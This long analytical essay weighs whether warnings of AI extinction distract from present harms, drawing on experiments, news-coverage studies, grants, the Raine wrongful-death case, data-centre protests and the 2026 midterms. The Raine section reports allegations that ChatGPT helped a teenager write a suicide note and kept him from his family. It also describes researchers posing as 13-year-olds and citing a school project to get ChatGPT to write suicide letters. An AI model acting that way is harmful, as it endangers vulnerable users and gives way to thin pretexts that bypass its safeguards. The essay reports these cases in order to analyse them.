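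Each study had four groups. One read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. Each of these three groups read five headlines with the opening lines of the articles. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they answered up to three questions about each: whether AI would be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

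| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
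| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards to account for results that arise by chance.

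The headlines about existential risk raised participants' estimates of the danger AI poses to humanity by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate risks mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Participants consistently thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, even after reading these headlines.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The distraction argument predicts this, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could be a contrast effect, since losing a job looks minor next to human extinction. But the third study found no fall. It was larger, and each participant rated every statement about immediate risks instead of just one, so the earlier result may well have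 been chance.

Only the first study found that reading about existential risks produced an increase in concern about immediate ones that remained after the adjustment. The LessWrong post therefore overstates the findings when it calls them "rather definitive" and says the increase was clear. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

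The experiment's main weakness is that its ratings let participants give every danger ten out of ten without saying which they would deal with first. They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which seems odd when existential risks mean catastrophe for humanity. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks and gave some a petition to sign, but their short article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also read just five headlines once, which is very different from living through several years of warnings.

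Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter in AI Snake Oil, admitted in response to the study that he had been wrong about distraction, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He had changed his mind over a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished individual opinions, which the experiment measured, from the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the evidence was against distraction in both cases. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, from which both camps had benefited although they were generally unwilling to work together.

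No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other surveys ask neighbouring questions:

- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard that March. It looked at how the event changed people's views of existential risk, which can't tell us what happened to their concern about bias.
- CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for getting them to act, in every demographic group. A message that moves so few people seems unlikely to use up the public's concern, although it might still work on legislators.
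- A survey of 82 people, done before Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, asked some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Starting with safety didn't reduce concern about bias, and support for policies against bias was somewhat higher. But 82 people are too few to detect anything except a large drop.

### How much space extinction gets in the news

Newspapers have limited space, so they are a better place to look for competition for attention. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise each negative effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

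*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that societal risks were the most common type in news coverage of AI risks, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, at about 7%, ahead of only environmental risks. In American outlets, misinformation alone appeared in about a fifth of the articles on AI risks, with almost the same share in left-leaning outlets (21.6%) as in right-leaning ones (20.8%).

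These figures make it hard to believe that extinction had crowded present harms out of the news, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so subscription newspapers may be under-represented. Counting articles also ignores prominence, and one front-page story about extinction may influence a minister more than ten reports about chatbots on inside pages. Coverage of AI was also growing quickly, so present harms could have lost some of their share of it while getting more articles than ever. Critics would have to decide whether that counts as distraction.

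Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied the ideas people use when they talk about AI. They gathered 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Their program represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. It then grouped related words into clusters, which the researchers labelled.

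Bias formed a cluster in both newspapers and tweets. In the newspapers, its closest words included "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes". Existential risk had its own cluster on Twitter, with words such as "destroy" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in the newspapers was a cluster the researchers called "X-risk Campaigns". Its closest words included "doomsday" but also "autonomous weapons", so it may partly reflect campaigns against killer robots, which are mostly not about extinction.

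Both subjects were thus established enough to have their own vocabulary, but the published list includes only some of the clusters and doesn't rank them by size. The tweets also stop on 20 April 2023, four weeks after the pause letter and before the extinction statement, so they miss most of the period that critics complain about. Anthis and colleagues suggest that concern about one AI risk may amplify concern about others, because people understand them in similar ways. They present this as an interpretation and say their methods can't establish causation.

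### Policies, searches and grants since 2023

Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher who felt closer to the existential-risk side gathered five kinds of evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Each was weak by itself, but the researcher thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that the warnings distract.

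Biden's executive order was the main policy evidence that warnings of extinction had not drawn attention from present harms. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, despite the many such warnings that spring. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on matters such as deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit was weak evidence of the opposite, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

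Later events have weakened this evidence. President Trump revoked the order, Britain's institute stopped working on bias, and European drafters took discrimination off their compulsory list. Present harms did lose official attention after the warnings became prominent, but in most of these cases existential-risk advocates didn't gain that attention. The Trump administration dropped "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", and the British announcement didn't mention loss of control.

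The European code fits the distraction argument best, because loss of control stayed on the compulsory list when discrimination was removed. But the drafters did not have to choose between the two, and an earlier draft had included both. Companies may accept only a limited number of compulsory duties, though, which would make it harder to include both. Present harms have received more attention outside these national and European institutions. Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

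The researcher used the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, a slight fall for "AI ethics", and a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Most topics showed no clear effect. The estimate assumed that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was unrealistic. Several AI ethics scholars also gained Twitter followers faster during the warnings than before. But people may look up a critic because a quarrel is in the news, without becoming more interested in hiring software. The figures end in 2023, so they can't show whether the interest lasted.

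The evidence on grants has held up better. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million and DAIR $1.1 million. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and Humanity AI has committed $500 million. Research on present harms has also grown. The conferences that Silva and Oduro examined published about 70% more ethics papers in 2025 than their yearly average since 2020.

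This growth doesn't refute the distraction argument, which is that present harms would have received more attention without the warnings. Dates don't help much to settle this, because so much happened at once. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter came out eight days later. Any change in funding or legislation that spring might have been due to the warnings or to a chatbot that millions of people were using.

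The comparison with environmentalism is the least useful of the five. Worry about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, but most of them had started reducing it first. Most environmentalists also care about both problems, whereas many AI ethics scholars think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible.

### Four effects that critics blame on the warnings

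*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which came out in a philosophy journal in March 2026, relies partly on that review. It reconstructs the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews, and attributes four effects to talk of existential risk:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate debates about policy and argue for regulating themselves.
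3. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians write laws about future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The causal claims are the weakest. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of doom. Executives in other industries have long influenced policy, and oil and tobacco companies used that influence to play down dangers, not exaggerate them. The paper also finds little sign that AI companies concentrate on the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.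 Similarly, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes.

The paper concludes that the argument is largely unsupported but concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias could prioritize removing racist material from training data, which could seem useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the reasoning is worth checking. It is mostly sound but goes too far in places. The paper says there is no evidence that warnings increased investment. Yet Anthis and colleagues mention that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. One founder's recollection doesn't prove much, but it is evidence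 about the companies at the centre of the dispute.

SB 1047 is also a poor example, because the distraction argument is partly about legislators' time, and they spent time on the bill before the governor vetoed it. California later enacted SB 53, another law about catastrophes, in 2025.

More seriously, the reconstruction leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen, which is that nobody can attend to everything. Richards and colleagues made this argument, and it doesn't depend on any of the four effects, which all involve hype, companies or the content of bills. The paper replies only briefly that attention is not always zero-sum, meaning that one cause can gain attention without another losing it. That is true, but it leaves open how often attention is zero-sum.

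### A test with something to lose

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't settle whether warnings of catastrophe draw institutions' attention from present harms, because an institution can neglect a problem without anyone changing their mind about it. A committee chair may care equally about discrimination and extinction but have time for only one hearing, and a university may have money for only one post. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiment as evidence about individuals but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

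A better study would make people choose between causes. For grants, a researcher could give panels of experienced grant reviewers the same fixed sum each to award. Every panel would read the same 30 proposals on present harms, such as an audit of hiring software. Half the panels would also read five proposals on preventing extinction, and the other half would read five equally good proposals on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria. If the panels that read about extinction gave less to present harms than the other panels did, that would be evidence of distraction, and if they gave more, that would be evidence that the warnings helped.

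If the budget is fixed, the panels can't show whether warnings persuade foundations to spend more on AI overall. Some panels should therefore be able to ask for extra money, as a foundation's staff can ask their board.

Legislators' time is harder to study, but the fellowship programmes that place AI specialists in congressional offices could make an experiment possible. When too many suitable offices request a fellow, a programme could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the winning and losing offices over the next two years, counting the bills they introduced, the hearings they requested and the hours their staff spent on AI. If the distraction argument is right, offices with a fellow who specialises in catastrophic risk would do less about discrimination and fraud than offices without one. If they did more about both, the fellow would probably have made them more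 interested in AI generally.

There are few fellows, so the study would have to combine several years of lotteries to detect a modest effect. It would also need the cooperation of the donors who pay for the fellowships, and they might not welcome a finding that their fellows displace other work on AI.

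## Child safety, jobs and data centres as contested additions

In September 2025 Matthew Raine told Congress how his 16-year-old son Adam had used ChatGPT in the months before killing himself. Fortune (2025) quotes Raine as saying that a "homework helper" had turned into a confidant "and then a suicide coach". Raine spoke for himself and was neither an AI ethics scholar nor an existential-risk advocate. Over the following year unions, people living near data centres and candidates for office also pressed complaints about AI, and both groups of experts had to decide how to respond to these newcomers.

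### Three explanations of one death

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death in August 2025. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that over thousands of messages it became his "closest confidant", and that it helped him write a suicide note and kept him from turning to family and friends (Fortune, 2025). They also object to its design, according to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT became a confidant and guided a teenager*, saying that the chatbot was always available, used emotional language and drew on its memory of earlier conversations to build intimacy. These are allegations, and a single case can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides.

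The Raines see the problem as a company selling a dangerous product to a child. They want compensation, but also to make sure that nothing like this happens again, according to DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025). Public officials have since defined the problem the same way. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors. They modelled the suit on a consumer-protection case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

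In Best's terms this is categorisation. Chatbots join social media in the category of products that companies offer to children without making them safe, and the category does not change. The groups that already owned the problem could therefore act quickly. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write suicide letters and, once they mentioned a school project, detailed plans for drug use and extreme diets. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, pushed for a Californian ballot measure on AI and child safety. If a court had to stretch the idea of a defective product to cover a conversation, that would be domain expansion, but the families have a strong incentive to argue that the existing idea already covers it.

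AI ethics scholars mostly agree with the families that these are cases of corporate liability. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) discuss the growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a paper on public hostility to AI. They argue that debates about whether AI is autonomous distract from corporate liability, which applies to any commercial product that kills somebody. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) similarly argues that chatbots are heavily geared towards keeping people engaged and telling them they are right, and that fixing this would conflict with the companies' pursuit of profit.

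Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains Adam Raine's death differently, citing it as a warning about AI that nobody controls. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the book's website, sets out the reasoning. It describes people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Some came to believe that they and the AI shared a messianic mission, and others fell in love with it. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that models have encouraged such delusions even though they readily agree that they shouldn't. Training has taught the models the right answer without making them act on it. The same gap between understanding morality and caring about it makes the paperclip machine dangerous, and it now exists in a product with millions of users.

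Soares and Yudkowsky put the suicide in a category they already had, failures to control AI, and use it as evidence that developers will also fail to control more powerful systems. This looks like domain expansion, but they don't propose to count suicide as an existential risk or argue, as Kasirzadeh might, that many such deaths could add up to the collapse of society.

| Who | What went wrong | Who should act | Kind of move |
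|---|---|---|---|
| The Raines and child-safety groups | A company sold children an unsafe product | Courts and state attorneys general | Categorisation |
| Luccioni and LaCroix | Talk of autonomous AI lets a company avoid ordinary liability | Courts and regulators, mostly using existing law | Frame dispute with existential-risk advocates |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Developers can't control what they train | Governments, by halting development | Categorisation, leading to a frame dispute over the cause |

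The Raines' complaint offers some support to both sides of the frame dispute. OpenAI chose to give ChatGPT a memory and to make it available all night, but it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted it to keep a suicidal boy from talking to his family. Both accounts could be partly right if the company trained the model to please users and got behaviour it did not intend. Internal records might show which account explains more. Evidence that staff knew a feature was risky and kept it because it increased use would support the parents, while evidence that they repeatedly tried and failed to remove the behaviour would support Soares.

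These deaths fall outside California's definition of catastrophe, regardless of how a court explains them, because even hundreds of suicides after separate conversations would not count as a single incident.

### What existential-risk advocates did with the issue

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, devoted its last newsletter of 2025 to these cases. ControlAI's *AI Psychosis* (2025) promises to explain how the mental health emergencies relate to "core unsolved problems in AI". It treats the harm as serious in itself and tells readers where to find help if they are thinking about suicide. But it also presents the harm as a symptom of those problems, and asks readers to contact their elected representatives about "the threat from AI" in general. This is closer to domain expansion than Soares's argument is, because somebody upset by a story about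 a chatbot ends up lobbying on the advocates' main concern.

Some on the existential-risk side did not think such alliances were worth keeping. One proposal was for safety advocates to make a deal on a federal law that overrides state AI laws, even though they would lose their allies in the wider movement against AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that this would confirm critics' suspicion that AI safety people are "in bed with industry". It also predicts that the advocates will badly need those allies, because other worries about AI will drown out concern about the most advanced systems.

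According to the same article, everyone agreed that such a law would have to leave room for state rules on child safety. After only a year or so as a public issue, protecting children from chatbots had thus become harder to bargain away than preventing extinction. Existential-risk advocates could join that campaign but could not take it over.

### Jobs, and the buildings that AI runs in

Job losses were a more familiar concern. Hendrycks and colleagues had listed mass unemployment among catastrophic risks in 2023, and both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* have a section on work. But workers often describe a different problem from machines simply becoming better than people. Luccioni and LaCroix note that employers gave AI as the reason for more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026, and argue that companies use it to justify insecure work before anyone has shown that it makes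 staff more productive. If AI is partly a pretext, warnings that it will soon do everybody's job help employers justify these decisions.

Some of their evidence on productivity is old. They cite a study in which programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but the study tested tools from early 2025, and the tools have improved enormously since. The charge of pretext doesn't depend on this study, because a manager can blame AI for redundancies whether or not the software works.

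Unions are also divided. Teachers' unions helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that opposes politicians close to the AI industry. Yet Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* calls data centres a "slippery target" for opponents of AI, partly because unions defend them. Those unions presumably have members who build data centres.

People who live near a data centre complain about electricity bills, water and pollution. Connecting a new site to the grid can take years, so some companies install gas generators beside the building. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how xAI's Colossus 1 relied on gas turbines, which led to local protests and legal action. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction.

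AI ethics scholars had an early claim to this subject, having warned about the environmental cost of large models in the Stochastic Parrots paper in 2021. But residents could object to a nearby turbine without knowing how language models work, and they had their own councils and ballots. Existential-risk advocates have a separate reason to welcome the residents' success, because developers need data centres to train more powerful systems. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. People worried about their bills might therefore slow AI down more than the 2023 pause letter did, but they wouldn't make any existing model safer, and developers could build in another country.

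### The November 2026 elections

The American midterm elections gave all these claims-makers a much larger audience. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that voters connect with data centres, and the time children spend with chatbots. The briefing does not list extinction among these issues, though advertisements occasionally raised it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

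Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) has the most complete count of advertisements. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries from July to the end of October. It found relevant advertisements in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Child protection and the dangers of AI came up less often.

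The search terms used for this count included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but the published list has nothing about jobs, extinction or superintelligence. The search could have missed an advertisement about a factory replacing its workers with AI, so the results are a poor guide to how these issues ranked against one another.

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their decision. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor. The results are compatible because the first question allowed only one answer, and most people chose something like the economy, while the second let them count AI as well.

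The campaign groups' results are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future, which venture capitalists and OpenAI's president funded to resist regulation, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's largest investment, a Senate candidate whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", was defeated. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, all of whom lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the wider swing to the Democrats.

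The record of Public First, a network that wants binding rules on advanced AI and gets much of its money from Anthropic, supports the warning. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost. If voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI safety, party should have mattered less. One of its few successful Republicans was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom other advertisements attacked for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Whether a candidate was on the right side of the AI issue evidently depended on how the issue was defined.

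The election results therefore do not show which definition of AI's dangers persuaded voters, or whether any of them did. Journalists disagree even about how much AI affected the elections overall. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win important races, while Hashim thinks that AI decided votes only in some local contests and ballot measures. The ballot measures are the best evidence because each concerned a single issue. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters went against data centres in 40 out of 41. But these results do not show voters' reasons, and somebody who voted for a moratorium may have been thinking of bills, noise or the end of the world.

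AI ethics scholars hardly took part as a group. Gage finds that they had influence but spent nothing on politics, and she treats the teachers' unions and technology workers as a separate faction, the "AI Populists". These newcomers believe that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. DAIR said nearly the same in its reply to the pause letter. The newcomers may have learned this view from the scholars or formed it from their own experience of employers. Either way, the scholars' account of who is to blame reached voters through organisations that the scholars don't run.

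WilmerHale expects members of the new Congress to ask companies how they test for bias, especially bias that matches the propaganda of foreign governments. That would give "bias" yet another meaning, one with little connection to unfair loans or missed diagnoses.

### Does catastrophe hide the quarrel over energy and work?

Luccioni and LaCroix think this opposition risks helping the companies. They describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, a sociological term for public outrage far out of proportion to the real harm of a supposed threat. Usually, outside authorities accuse an unpopular minority. In this case, they argue, executives are raising the alarm about an imaginary, all-powerful version of the product they sell. While people discuss whether a future machine will escape, they put off asking who owns the data, who gets the electricity and who keeps the profits. Protesters who carry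 pictures of killer robots to a data centre make this worse, because they too treat AI as a single creature with a will of its own.

The events of autumn 2026 don't fit well with the claim that talk of catastrophe hides conflicts over energy. In September, the heads of the major AI companies called for development to slow down. In a poll that month, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Yet voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves call the subject one of the most bipartisan of the election. The conflicts might still have been fiercer without the warnings, a possibility that the experiments on distraction can't rule out either. The same polling also gives Luccioni and LaCroix some support, because 60% of voters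 thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, and that trust could help a company write its own rules.

"Moral panic" is also a hard term to use fairly. It implies that fear exceeds the real harm, but the size of the harm from advanced AI is the point in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix can reasonably say that a turbine's fumes are more certain than a rogue superintelligence, but they give no estimate of the superintelligence risk to show that the public is overreacting to it.

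Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is strongest on liability. They write that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" AI made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the software. Worry about control doesn't have to excuse a company, because one that can't control its product may be negligent for selling it, and Soares probably wouldn't object to a court saying so. But defendants look for excuses where they can. If OpenAI's lawyers ever tell a jury that nobody could have predicted what ChatGPT would say to Adam Raine, that defence would be a strong example for Luccioni and LaCroix's argument.
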